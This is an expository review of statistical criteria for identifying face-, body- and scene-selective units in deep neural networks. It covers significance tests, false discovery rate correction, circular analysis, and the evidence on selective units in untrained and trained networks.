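The Wilcoxon rank-sum test ignores the size of the responses and uses only their order. The researcher sorts the responses to both categories into one list, numbers them from lowest to highest, and adds up the ranks of the faces to get W. Then

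U = W − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2

is the number of face-and-other pairs in which the face produced the larger response, with ties counting as half. Dividing U by n₁n₂ gives the share of pairs that the faces "win", which is 50% if the unit has no preference. With 288 pictures in each category, a share of about 58% is enough for a p of 0.001. One freakishly large response counts for no more than a slightly large one, which helps when a few odd pictures dominate a mean.

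All these criteria can return an empty list. The top-1% rule can't, because it ranks the units and keeps a fixed share. In language models, for instance, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) describes a search for units that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The researchers took the absolute value of each unit's activations and computed Welch's t, a version of the two-sample test that does not assume equal standard deviations:

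t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

They kept the 1% of units with the largest values and checked that the main results held with 0.5% and 5%. Using a fixed share makes it easier to compare networks or layers, since every group has the same relative size. But it selects 1% of units even in a network that has no selective units.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) ranked units this way in Topo-Omni, a network for video, sound and text whose units have positions on a two-dimensional sheet. They kept the top 1% of units to map the network's regions and the top 10% to predict brain responses. To find face and scene units, they compared each category only with objects. A unit can score highly on such a contrast if it responds strongly to both faces and bodies, or if it responds to everything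 except objects.

They then measured the responses again on held-out runs, where the preferences remained but were modest, with a d′ of 0.36 for the face region and 0.21 for the scene region. Yet the face region's 339 units gave a t of 27.4 for faces against the other categories. The test was correctly paired, because every unit responds to both faces and the other categories. The sample consists of units instead of pictures, so the high t means that the preference was consistent across units, which can be true even of a small preference. The t also overstates the evidence, because training had pushed neighboring units to respond alike, and 339 similar units provide much less evidence than 339 independent ones.

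The unit from the earlier table shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The rank-sum figure is based on the assumption that the unit's responses are normally distributed.

| Measure | Comparison | Unit's score | Typical cut-off | Selective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | Each category | Lowest t: 1.2 | About 2 before correction | No |
| 2:1 ratio | Each category | Lowest ratio: 1.05 | 2 | No |
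| Rank-sum test | Each category | Lowest share of wins: 53% | About 58% | No |
| FSI | All non-faces together | 0.48 | 1/3 | Yes |
| d′ | All non-faces together | 1.18 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Top 1% | Faces against objects | t: 16.8 | Depends on the other units | Probably |

Most of the disagreement in this example comes from the choice between testing each category separately and pooling them, not from the formulas. With bodies as the only comparison, the FSI would fall to 0.03 and d′ to 0.1.

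### How well the measures agree

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four of these measures on real networks. Their main network was a VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers and is deeper than AlexNet, trained simultaneously to recognize individual faces and categorize objects. They chose it because earlier work had found a distinct set of filters that it needed for faces, and they could check the measures against those filters. They also used a second network trained on the same two tasks, along with a copy of it saved before training.

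They showed the networks fLoc, recorded the ReLU outputs in five layers from the second to the last, and applied four criteria:

| Measure | Criterion for a face-selective unit |
|---|---|
| FSI | Above 0.3 for faces against non-face pictures |
| d′ | Above 0.65 |
| Rank-sum test | p below 0.001, with a preference for faces over all other classes |
| t-test | Faces above each other category, with a corrected p below 0.05 |

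The FSI marked up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, while none of the other measures marked more than 3%. Its cut-off of 0.3 is slightly more lenient than one-third (a ratio of about 1.86 instead of 2), but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Comparing faces with non-faces in general may explain more of the difference, because it includes units that also respond strongly to one other category. The FSI also ignores variability, so a unit that is inactive for most pictures and responds irregularly to a few faces can have a high ratio and still fail a significance test.

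For whole filters, the order of the measures changed, and d′ marked the most as selective, up to 35%. Averaging a filter's outputs over positions consistently gave fewer selective filters than taking the L2 norm or the maximum, as one would expect if faces activate these filters in only part of the frame. Only the FSI showed a clear rise in face selectivity from early layers to late ones, so a researcher who used one of the other three measures on this network could have concluded that selectivity doesn't grow with depth.

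These percentages can't show which measure is best, so Lado and Dobs ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by how lesioning them affected performance, and compared this ranking with each measure of selectivity. The FSI matched it most closely, with a rank correlation of −0.29. The correlation is negative apparently because the two scales run in opposite directions. A perfect match would be −1, so even the best of the four measures was a weak guide to which filters mattered most. The other three gave rankings similar to one another but different from those of both the FSI and the lesions. These results come from one layer of one network, with each filter's outputs combined by the L2 norm, so they are little evidence of whether the FSI would be the best measure elsewhere.

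The measures gave much more similar results when Lado and Dobs tested the selected filters for information about identity. They took 96 filters selected with each measure, the largest number available for all four, and trained linear classifiers to identify 100 people. They had ten photographs of each person, and in each round they trained on nine and tested on the tenth. Accuracy was very similar for all four sets of filters, and Lado and Dobs conclude that the measures capture comparable information relevant to the task. But the network had been trained to recognize faces, so many filters in its last convolutional layer probably carry information about identity. Without the accuracy for 96 filters not selected with any of the measures, it is hard to tell whether the four measures are equally good at finding the important filters or whether almost any 96 filters would have given similar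 accuracy.

From the seventh convolutional layer onward, the four measures ranked individual units more similarly in the trained network than in the untrained one, and their agreement improved with depth only in the trained network. In an untrained network, therefore, which units count as the most face-selective depends more on the choice of measure.

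## Correcting for thousands of tests with the false discovery rate

At the usual 5% significance threshold, a unit that responds equally to faces and bodies has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference between them. If none of the 43,264 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer truly distinguished faces from bodies, running a t-test on each would still give about 2,160 significant results, about half of them showing a stronger response to faces.

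The one-versus-each rule removes most of these false positives, because a face-selective unit must pass five comparisons. If a unit responds equally strongly and equally variably to all six kinds of fLoc picture, its response to faces will be significantly higher than its response to each of the other five at the 5% level only about three times in 10,000, or for about a dozen units in the layer. The rule gives much less protection against units that are almost face-selective. If a unit truly prefers faces to four of the other categories but responds equally to faces and bodies, only one comparison has to be passed by chance. At an uncorrected 5%, that happens one time in 40.

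The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 43,264 tests, p must be below about 0.0000012, which requires a t of about 4.9. This limits the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false positive in the layer, to 5%. *Controlling the familywise error rate in functional neuroimaging*, a 2003 review, describes this rate as the standard measure of error in multiple testing. But the correction misses many real preferences. A unit with a true effect size d of 0.25 typically produces a t of around 3 with fLoc and reaches 4.9 only about 3% of the time.

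### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that in many problems a few errors do little harm if the list of findings is long. One example is a company that screens chemicals for possible drugs. It wants as many candidates as possible and can tolerate some false leads, as long as they don't swamp the next stage of testing. They proposed to control the expected share of errors among the findings. If R units pass and V of them are false positives, the false discovery rate is

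FDR = the expected value of V/R,

where V/R counts as 0 if no unit passes. When there are no real effects at all, every finding is false, so the FDR equals the familywise error rate. When there are real effects, the FDR is usually lower, which leaves room for a more lenient threshold.

The procedure for keeping the FDR at or below a chosen level q is short:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
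2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, the third with 3q/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its limit.
4. Accept that result and all those with smaller p-values.

With ten tests and q = 5%, the limits rise in steps of 0.005.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Uncorrected (0.05) | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
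| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.015 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.020 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.025 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.030 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.040 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.045 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.050 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

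Six results pass, compared with two under Bonferroni and seven without correction. Every p-value up to the last one within its limit passes, even if an earlier one exceeds its own limit. If the fifth p-value were 0.027 instead of 0.021, it would exceed its limit of 0.025, but all six would still pass because the sixth is below its limit of 0.030.

Benjamini and Hochberg also describe a more intuitive way to get the same answer. At a cut-off of 0.028, ten tests with no real effects would produce 0.28 false positives on average. Six results pass, so the estimated share of false positives among them is at most 0.28/6, or 4.7%. A cut-off of 0.041 would let in a seventh result but raise the estimate to 0.41/7, or 5.9%. The procedure uses the highest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below 5%. In a network layer, the cut-off is therefore roughly 5% of the share of units that pass. If 10% of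 the units pass, the cut-off is a p of about 0.005.

Benjamini and Hochberg tested their procedure on a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial included 15 comparisons of complications and deaths, with no correction for their number, and nine of the p-values were below 0.05. Three comparisons remained significant after Bonferroni correction and four with the new procedure, which added the difference in deaths (p = 0.0095).

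The 5% is a long-run average, so the share of errors in any one list can be higher or lower. *New Procedures for False Discovery Control* (Genovese, 2004) presents methods that aim to control the actual share in a given list. Network studies generally rely on the average.

Early fMRI studies commonly used an uncorrected p of 0.001 at each voxel, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. With 100,000 voxels, that threshold can produce about 100 false positives. Bonferroni and similar corrections tended to miss too much real activation, so *Thresholding of statistical maps in functional neuroimaging using the false discovery rate* (Genovese, Lazar and Nichols, 2002) introduced FDR control to the field, a few years after the procedure was first published. By 2017, most studies corrected in some way. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample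 Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found that 95.6% of 388 articles from that year reported corrected statistics. An FDR of 5% was a familiar choice by the time researchers began running localizers on networks.

### Correcting each comparison and then intersecting

Prince and colleagues calculated an FDR cut-off for each of the five comparisons and kept the units that passed all five. This limits the expected share of false positives to 5% in each of the five lists, but not necessarily in the final set.

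Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, and we test only two comparisons, faces against bodies and faces against scenes. Of these units, 1,900 truly prefer faces to bodies, a different 1,900 truly prefer faces to scenes, and none has both preferences, so the layer has no face-selective units by the one-versus-each rule. Suppose also that the tests are one-sided and detect every real preference, and that errors in the two comparisons are independent.

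In the comparison with bodies, 8,100 units have no real preference. The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off is a p of about 0.0099, so about 80 of these units pass by chance. They make up 4% of the about 1,980 units that pass. The comparison with scenes gives the same numbers.

About 19 of the 1,900 units that truly respond more to faces than to bodies also pass the comparison with scenes by chance. Another 19 truly respond more to faces than to scenes and pass the comparison with bodies by chance. Of the 6,200 units with neither preference, fewer than one is expected to pass both tests. The final set therefore has about 38 units, all of them false positives.

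The procedure allows more false positives when a list is longer. Here, real preferences made each list long enough to allow 80 errors. The intersection then removed nearly all the units with a real preference over only one category and kept the rest, which had passed the other test by chance.

Bonferroni doesn't have this problem. A false unit can enter the final set only by passing at least one comparison by chance, and with 43,264 units, each false unit has at most a 0.05/43,264 chance of doing so. The chance that the set contains any false units is therefore at most 5%, without further adjustment for the number of comparisons.

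For FDR, the size of the problem depends on how many units are truly selective. If 200 units in the example preferred faces to both categories, in addition to the two groups of 1,900, the final set would also include about 42 false units, or 17% of the total. With 1,000 truly selective units, the false share would be about 5.5%, only slightly above the nominal level. The layers of trained networks can be closer to the second case. Even if one in 40 of the mixed-selective units that van Dyck and Dobs found passed as face-selective by chance, these false positives would make up only about 0.05% of a layer, compared with up to about 12% for the face-selective units. The error is more serious in layers with very few selective units, or when a category has many near misses.

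### The largest p-value

The remedy is to correct once instead of five times, by applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to 43,264 p-values, one per unit. Each is the largest of the unit's five p-values, which comes from its weakest comparison. The p-values should be one-sided, so that a strong preference for bodies over faces gives a p near 1 instead of near 0.

This works because a unit is a false positive if *any* of its five preferences is absent. The p-value for an absent preference falls below 0.01 at most 1% of the time, and the largest of the five p-values is at least as large as that one, so it also falls below 0.01 at most 1% of the time. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) established this rule for brain images in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, because researchers often look for voxels that show several effects at once. They note that the comparisons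 don't need to be independent. The localizer's five comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same faces, so an unusual sample of faces affects every one of them.

Nichols and colleagues were correcting a common mistake. An older test also used the weakest effect, but compared it with what would happen if *none* of the effects were real. Five independent effects are rarely all moderately large by chance, so that test had a very lenient threshold. All five one-sided p-values could be as high as 0.54 and still give a joint result at the 5% level, since 0.54⁵ is about 0.05. Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), in *Conjunction revisited*, responded by reframing the question as whether "k or more effects" are real. In those terms, the older test supports the conclusion that at least one effect is real, but a face-selective unit needs all five.

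Geneticists have the same problem when they look for a gene whose effect appears in all of several studies. Statisticians call this replicability testing. Each study corresponds to a comparison category in the localizer. Even if the error rate is acceptable within each study, it can be too high among the findings that all the studies share.

The remedy reduces false positives but makes the test less sensitive. In the example with no face-selective units, it would correctly select nothing about 98% of the time. In the version with 200, the share of selected units that are false positives would drop from 17% to about 2%. This is well below 5% because the largest p-value is a conservative measure for units that lack more than one of the preferences. The p cut-off would fall from about 0.011 to about 0.001, because the procedure now counts only units that pass both comparisons, and the required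 t would rise from 2.3 to 3.1. With 288 pictures per category, a unit whose true preference for faces over bodies has a d of 0.25 would pass that comparison about 76% of the time under the old cut-off, but only about 47% under the new one.

### Units that share a filter

The basic proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure assumes that the tests are independent, at least for the units without a real preference, but tests on units in a convolutional layer are not. Units that share a filter apply the same weights, and neighboring units receive mostly the same part of the image. All the units in a layer also respond to the same pictures. If the faces in the set happen to be a little rounder than most faces, every unit that responds to curves will look more face-selective than it is.

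Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a high score on a test with no real effect must not make high scores on the other tests less likely. According to *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis*, this assumption is reasonable for brain images because researchers smooth them, which makes neighboring voxels more alike.

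The assumption of positive dependence is less clearly reasonable for a network. Units at neighboring positions of one filter are likely to be positively correlated, but two different filters can have nearly opposite weights, so one responds strongly where the other responds weakly. Two-sided tests need even stronger assumptions, and Benjamini and Yekutieli did not settle how widely the guarantee holds for them.

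They also gave a version that works under any dependence. It replaces q with q divided by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 43,264 tests this sum is about 11.25, so a researcher who wanted an FDR of 5% would run the procedure at 0.44%. If 10% of the units passed in either case, the required t would rise from about 2.8 to 3.5. This is a modest increase for a network, where the effects are often large. Even the body-selective units that Prince and colleagues found, the weakest of their four groups, had an average t of 7.38. The stricter cut-off would therefore mainly remove units that barely passed the looser one.

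Dependence also makes errors come in groups. If the pictures happen to favor one filter, it may produce dozens of false units, but none with another set of pictures. The average share of errors can still be below 5%, but the share in a single experiment becomes less predictable. Chumbley, Worsley and colleagues (2010), in *Topological FDR for neuroimaging*, addressed a related problem in brain images by applying the procedure to peaks of activity instead of voxels, so that a broad patch of activity doesn't count as hundreds of separate discoveries. The closest equivalent in a network would be to test whole filters.

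Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, counted units that share a filter individually because their selectivity appeared to differ from one position to another. This is a good reason to measure the units separately, but it does not make them independent. A report of 500 selective units is easier to interpret if it also gives the number of filters they come from.

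### A cut-off that depends on the other units

A Bonferroni cut-off depends only on the number of tests, but an FDR cut-off also depends on their results. Whether a unit counts as "selective" under FDR therefore depends partly on the results for the other units in the same correction.

Suppose 1% of the units in an early layer and 20% of those in a late layer pass a comparison. The cut-off is a p-value of about 0.0005 (a t-value of about 3.5) in the early layer and about 0.01 (a t-value of about 2.6) in the late one. A unit with a t-value of 3 would pass in the late layer and fail in the early one, even if the two units responded identically to every picture. If the layers were the same size and a researcher corrected them together, both would have a t-value cut-off of about 2.8.

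Prince and colleagues corrected each layer separately, while Mehrer and colleagues corrected across all units in the network. Both approaches are legitimate, since Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR at 5% in several separate groups of tests also controls it at 5% overall, provided the groups are large and don't consist entirely of tests with no real effect. They compare FDR with familywise correction using a study of low-level lead exposure in children, which had 35 outcomes in three groups. A familywise correction left six significant outcomes when applied to each group separately, but only two when applied to all 35 together. The FDR procedure left nine in both cases.

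A single cut-off is better for comparing layers, though. Separate cut-offs are more lenient in layers where selective units are common, so they exaggerate differences between layers in the number of selective units. This may have contributed to Prince and colleagues' finding that the proportion of selective units tended to rise with depth. They also found that the average t of the selective units rose with depth. Separate cut-offs can't explain that result, because a more lenient cut-off includes weaker units, which lowers the average.

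The cut-off also differs among the five comparisons within a layer. It will be lenient for faces versus scrambled pictures if most units respond more to faces, and strict for faces versus bodies if few units distinguish the two.

Two-sided tests count preferences in both directions toward the number of units that pass, which can cause a further problem that one-sided tests avoid. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, of which 3,000 truly prefer bodies to faces, 50 truly prefer faces to bodies, and the rest have no preference. If the tests detect every real preference, the cut-off will be about 0.016, and about 110 of the units with no preference will pass, half in each direction. About 3.5% of all the units that pass are false positives, but the list of units that prefer faces has 50 real members and 55 false ones.

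### What a p-value means without noise

A standard network's responses have no measurement noise, so a unit's p-value is evidence only about whether other pictures of the same kinds would give the same result.

With fLoc, a tiny p-value is evidence that a unit would respond more strongly to new gray portraits on scrambled backgrounds than to new pictures like the comparison ones. It is not evidence about color snapshots, profiles or dogs, although the category name may suggest a broader group. Even the narrower claim assumes that the pictures are like a random sample, and researchers usually assemble them from whatever sources they have.

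The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent. This is doubtful for the video frames that Dipani and Ratan Murty used as an alternative to fLoc. If the five frames from each clip were nearly identical, the set would be roughly equivalent to 58 independent pictures per category, and t would be too large by a factor of about 2.2. A t of 7 should then be about 3.1.

A more basic problem is that the null hypothesis is almost never exactly true in a network. The hypothesis is that a unit's average response to all possible faces of a certain kind equals its average response to all possible bodies of a certain kind. This holds for units that output zero for every image, but for nearly any other unit the two averages will differ at least slightly, even if the weights are random. This helps explain why some units in untrained networks pass an FDR correction.

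With enough pictures, nearly every unit would count as selective for whichever category had the highest average response, however small the margin. FDR control would not prevent this, because it guards against preferences that arise from the particular choice of pictures. A unit that really does respond more to faces is not a false discovery, even if the difference is trivial.

### From t to effect size

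The effect size d doesn't have this weakness. With n pictures in each of two categories, it is related to t by

t = d × √(n/2).

With 288 pictures per category, a t of 3 has a two-sided p of 0.0028 but corresponds to a d of only 0.25. If the responses are normally distributed, a random face then produces a larger response than a random body only about 57% of the time, so this unit alone would distinguish faces from bodies little better than chance.

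The same unit would also get very different p-values from image sets of different sizes. With a d of 0.25, the expected t is 1.25 for 50 pictures per category, 1.5 for 72, and 3 for 288. The first two would not be significant even without correction. A study with more pictures can therefore report more selective units in the same network because it can detect weaker preferences.

### Thresholds in use

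Published studies use different thresholds and numbers of pictures. Janini and Cichy required a p below 0.001 in each comparison. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, required only a p below 0.05 in each and reported no correction for the number of units. They compared a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with a copy also trained to produce numerical summaries of image captions. They selected units with half of their fLoc pictures and measured selectivity with the other half.

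The last column of the table gives the smallest difference between two categories that passes each threshold. The figures assume two-sided tests and, for the rank-sum tests, normally distributed responses.

| Study | Threshold for each comparison | Pictures per category | Smallest d that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince and colleagues | FDR of 5%, separately for each comparison and layer | 288 | About 0.23 if 10% of units pass |
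| Mehrer and colleagues | FDR of 5% across the network; rank-sum test of faces against places only | 50 | About 0.6 if 10% of units pass |
| Lu and Wang | p below 0.05, uncorrected | 72 | 0.33 |
| Baek and colleagues | p below 0.001, uncorrected; rank-sum test | 200 | About 0.34 |
| Janini and Cichy | p below 0.001 | 150 | 0.38 |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty | t above 7 | 288 | 0.58 |

Ranking the thresholds by the size of the difference they require gives quite a different order from ranking them by p-value. Lu and Wang's threshold is the most lenient by p-value, but with only 72 pictures per category it probably requires a larger difference than Prince and colleagues' corrected threshold. The thresholds of Lu and Wang and of Baek and colleagues differ by a factor of 50 in p but require almost the same d.

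The uncorrected threshold is still not safe. With few pictures, the measured d is less reliable, so more of the units that pass will have a true preference well below 0.33, or none. In Lu and Wang's study, a unit whose true responses to faces and bodies were equal, and stronger than its responses to everything else, would still pass as face-selective one time in 40. They selected units with one half of the pictures and tested them with the other. A preference that arose by chance in the first half should disappear on average in the second, so the selection does not inflate the selectivity they report for the group as a whole. It can inflate their counts of selective units, which come from the first half.

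Dipani and Ratan Murty avoided most of these problems by treating a t above 7 as a criterion for choosing units, not as a statistical inference about each one. They used the same threshold to choose voxels in the brain. A t of 7 has a two-sided p of about 7 in a trillion, so chance would produce far less than one false positive among AlexNet's 43,264 units, and the choice between FDR and Bonferroni no longer matters. The threshold is also the same in every layer and network, which makes counts easier to compare. However, the effect size it requires still depends on the number of pictures. The scrambled category has only 144, so a t of 7 there requires a d of about 0.71 instead of 0.58. Requiring a minimum d for every comparison, and checking that the result is significant, would give the threshold the same meaning across image sets of different sizes.

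## Which networks contain selective units

A unit passes a localizer test by responding strongly to one category in one set of pictures. Measuring it again on the same pictures will show the same preference, so the second measurement adds no evidence. Treating it as evidence is a mistake that neuroscientists call circular analysis or double dipping. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues made these terms familiar in a 2009 article. The voxel-sniffing that critics found in early fMRI work is one form of this mistake.

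Selecting units and measuring their selectivity on the same pictures can greatly inflate the result. Suppose none of the 43,264 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer distinguishes faces from objects, and a researcher tests them with 50 pictures of each and keeps the 1% with the highest t-values. On those pictures, the chosen units will typically average a t of about 2.7 and an effect size d of about 0.53. A bar chart of their responses would appear to show modest but clear face selectivity. On new pictures, both averages should be close to zero.

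Selection also exaggerates real preferences. If every unit in a layer has a true preference that gives an average t of 2, and the threshold is 3, a unit will pass only if its t on the selection pictures happens to be at least 1 above its average. The t values of the units that pass will average about 3.5 on the selection pictures and 2 on new ones.

### Two ways to check

The simpler remedy is to split one image set, as Lu and Wang did with their fLoc pictures. The parts don't have to be equal. Baek and colleagues prepared 260 pictures per category, used 200 to select units, and kept 60 for later tests.

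Splitting an image set in half can expose chance preferences, but both halves share the set's peculiarities. If the faces are all ovals of about the same size, a unit that responds to ovals of that size will appear face-selective on both halves. The second remedy is to test units on pictures from a different source, such as the color probe set of Prince and colleagues. A unit that prefers faces both in gray on scrambled texture and in color on plain white probably isn't responding to the background. Failure on the second set is harder to interpret, because an unfamiliar background might disrupt a real preference for faces. Failure still shows that the preference is limited to certain kinds of face picture.

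*Beyond Routing* (Tangtartharakul and Storrs, 2026) gives an example of an error that split halves would probably have missed. It studied networks that contain several subnetworks, called experts, and normally send each picture to only two of them. To find out what each expert responded to, Tangtartharakul and Storrs passed every picture through all of the experts and looked at the pictures that produced the largest outputs. With STL10, an image set with ten categories, one expert looked deer-selective. With THINGS, which covers 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most strongly to grainy, finely detailed pictures, and the deer photographs happened to have that texture. The same mistake is possible with units, although a unit is much smaller than an expert.

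Researchers also differ in what they require on the second set. Prince and colleagues repeated the t-tests and compared each unit's new t-values with its old ones. Janini and Cichy, like Dipani and Ratan Murty, averaged the responses of all the selected units in a layer and tested whether this average was higher for the preferred category. The average can still be higher for faces when many units no longer prefer them, for example if half the units keep a strong preference and the other half lose theirs.

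### Face-selective units in random networks

Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in 100 untrained copies of AlexNet with random weights. The fifth convolutional layer had 250 of these units on average, about 0.6% of the layer, with a standard deviation of 63 between copies. The share was about 0.5% in each of the third and fourth layers, and the first two layers had almost none.

The stimuli were modified fLoc pictures in six categories: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other five categories on an uncorrected rank-sum test.

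The researchers took several further tests as evidence that the units respond to whole faces. The units responded less to faces cut into small patches and rearranged, to upside-down faces, and to "texforms", which keep the texture of a face but lose its overall shape. The result for rearranged faces is weak evidence, because the units seem to have been selected partly for responding more to intact faces than to scrambled ones. The result for upside-down faces is also unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen the units for their responses to upright faces.

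In one random network with 465 face-selective units, far more than the average, a classifier trained on those units distinguished faces from other pictures almost as well as one trained on the entire layer. A classifier trained on units with no category preference did much worse. However, units selective for the other categories worked about as well as the face-selective ones, so the result doesn't show that the face-selective units had a special role.

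Baek and colleagues also varied the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value, and the number of face-selective units hardly changed. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number mostly scales the layer's outputs, and the result of a rank-sum test doesn't depend on the scale of the responses.

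Networks with random weights can contain face-selective units because images that look alike tend to produce similar responses, even in a unit that computes an arbitrary function of the image. If the faces in a set resemble one another and differ from the other images, a given unit will tend to respond either strongly or weakly to nearly all of them. Among tens of thousands of units, some will respond strongly to the faces and weakly to the other images.

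The same reasoning applies to any category of similar-looking things, and the results support this. The random network with 465 face-selective units also had 772 units selective for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Baek and colleagues tested random networks on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and found selective units for 39 categories, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. Categories whose pictures produced tightly clustered responses tended to have more selective units (r = 0.59).

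Baek and colleagues conclude that faces may not be special. They suggest that random wiring could give a newborn animal a rough preference for faces, which experience then refines. They add that this preference may differ from the one found in adults, and that genes may still determine where in the brain it survives.

Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), from the same group, extended the claim to furniture and other objects in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*. They rendered pictures of nine kinds of object from 3D models and showed them to 20 AlexNets with random weights. The fifth convolutional layer had an average of 565 toilet-selective units, 339 sofa-selective units and 294 monitor-selective units. The other six categories averaged 32 each. There were more than twice as many toilet-selective units as the face-selective units Baek and colleagues had found, although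 the two studies used different pictures and comparison categories. As a group, the toilet-selective units still responded more to toilets than to other objects when the toilets were turned 45 degrees to the side, but not when they were in full profile.

### Failures on new images

Prince and colleagues tested an untrained AlexNet with fLoc and also found many selective units. In fc6, the first fully connected layer, 14.6% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after self-supervised training. The average t was 6.6 before training and 13.4 after. The clearest difference was that only the trained network's units kept their preferences on the color probe set.

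Janini and Cichy found the same thing in an untrained ResNet-50. They used their own pictures to pick out candidate face- and scene-selective units, but the candidates did not stay selective on either fLoc or the color probe set. The two studies used different networks and selected units with different pictures, so the failure isn't due to a quirk of fLoc.

Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20 untrained networks, using five different sets of random weights for each of four designs. The designs were AlexNet, two sizes of ResNet, and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another. None of the networks met the criterion for selectivity across faces, bodies and scenes with a t above 7. Some networks probably did have units that reached 7, because the description of the methods says only that "several" had none. When the researchers lowered the threshold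 to 3, they found selective units, but the units' preferences were not consistent on new pictures.

| Study | Untrained networks | Threshold for each comparison | Selective units found | Result with new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | 100 AlexNets | p below 0.001, uncorrected | About 0.6% of the fifth convolutional layer, for faces | Stronger responses to new faces than to non-faces |
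| Prince and colleagues | AlexNet | FDR of 5% | 14.6% of fc6, for four categories together | Preferences did not carry over |
| Janini and Cichy | ResNet-50 | p below 0.001 | Candidates for faces and scenes | Preferences did not carry over to either of two sets |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty | 20 networks of four designs | t above 7, then above 3 | No network met the criterion at 7; units found at 3 | Inconsistent at 3 |

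The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. All four found units in random networks that prefer one category within a given set of pictures. Baek and colleagues' threshold corresponds to a t of about 3.3, so most of their units would have passed Dipani and Ratan Murty's lower threshold but not the higher one. Prince and colleagues found a much larger share of selective units than Baek and colleagues did, though in a different layer and for four categories instead of one.

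The disagreement is over how the units respond to new pictures. Baek and colleagues tested their units on four sets of new faces: 50 held back from the original set, 16 from experiments on monkeys, 50 photographs from a face-recognition collection, and 50 computer-generated faces. The units' average response to each set was higher than their response to non-face pictures. But all four sets contained only faces. The non-face pictures seem to have come from the original set, so the new faces could also have differed from them in lighting, framing or background. The 50 held-back faces avoid this problem, but they share the style of the pictures used to select the units.

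The color probe set replaced every category at once, which makes it a fairer test of whether a unit prefers faces to other things. The untrained units failed that test, so the evidence favors the critics. Random networks contain units that reliably prefer the faces in a certain style of picture, but none of the four studies gives good evidence that these units prefer faces in general. However, none of the three critical studies repeated Baek and colleagues' exact procedure. The most direct test would be to select units with the six categories from that procedure and then show those units the color probe set. Cheon and colleagues' paper doesn't settle the matter, because it appeared before the critical studies and used new views of the same kinds of rendered object.

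### What trained networks contain

Trained networks pass the stricter tests. Dipani and Ratan Murty examined 35 of them, including convolutional networks and transformers, trained on various tasks and image collections. All 35 contained face-, body- and scene-selective units at a threshold of t > 7. On the color probe set, each group of units still responded most, on average, to its preferred category. For each type of unit, they examined only the layer whose selective units best matched the corresponding brain region, so their result doesn't show that selective units exist at every depth.

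Prince and colleagues found small groups of selective units in every layer of their self-supervised AlexNet. Both the share of selective units and the strength of their preferences tended to increase with depth, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.92 respectively (1 would mean an increase at every layer). Training with labels made little difference to whether selective units appeared. They were also present in an AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet images and in one trained with a different self-supervised method, although the latter had fewer body-selective units.

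Units in early layers that pass a first test for selectivity may not be selective. Janini and Cichy tested the outputs of four successive stages in eight self-supervised ResNet-50s. In the last stage, which has about 100,000 units, 3.6% were face-selective and 3.2% were scene-selective, or more than 3,000 of each. In all eight networks, these groups kept their preferences on both fLoc and the color probe set. Candidate units from earlier stages had passed the same first test but did not keep their preferences on both sets.

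A unit that detects horizontal edges can test as scene-selective with one image set and show no preference with another whose scenes have no more horizontal detail than its other images. Early layers have many such units, so their count of selective units depends more on the images than on how the network processes scenes.

The share of selective units doesn't always rise with depth either. In Lu and Wang's ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet's labels, it rose at first and then fell in the later layers. In the last stage, 2.01% of units were selective for faces and 0.80% for places, both lower than Janini and Cichy's figures. The difference may not be due to self-supervised training, because the two studies compared faces with different categories. Lu and Wang left out fLoc's objects, so one of their face-selective units could respond even more strongly to cars.

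| Study | Network and layer | Training | Face-selective | Scene-selective | What faces had to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janini and Cichy | ResNet-50, last stage | Self-supervised | 3.6% | 3.2% | Objects, scenes |
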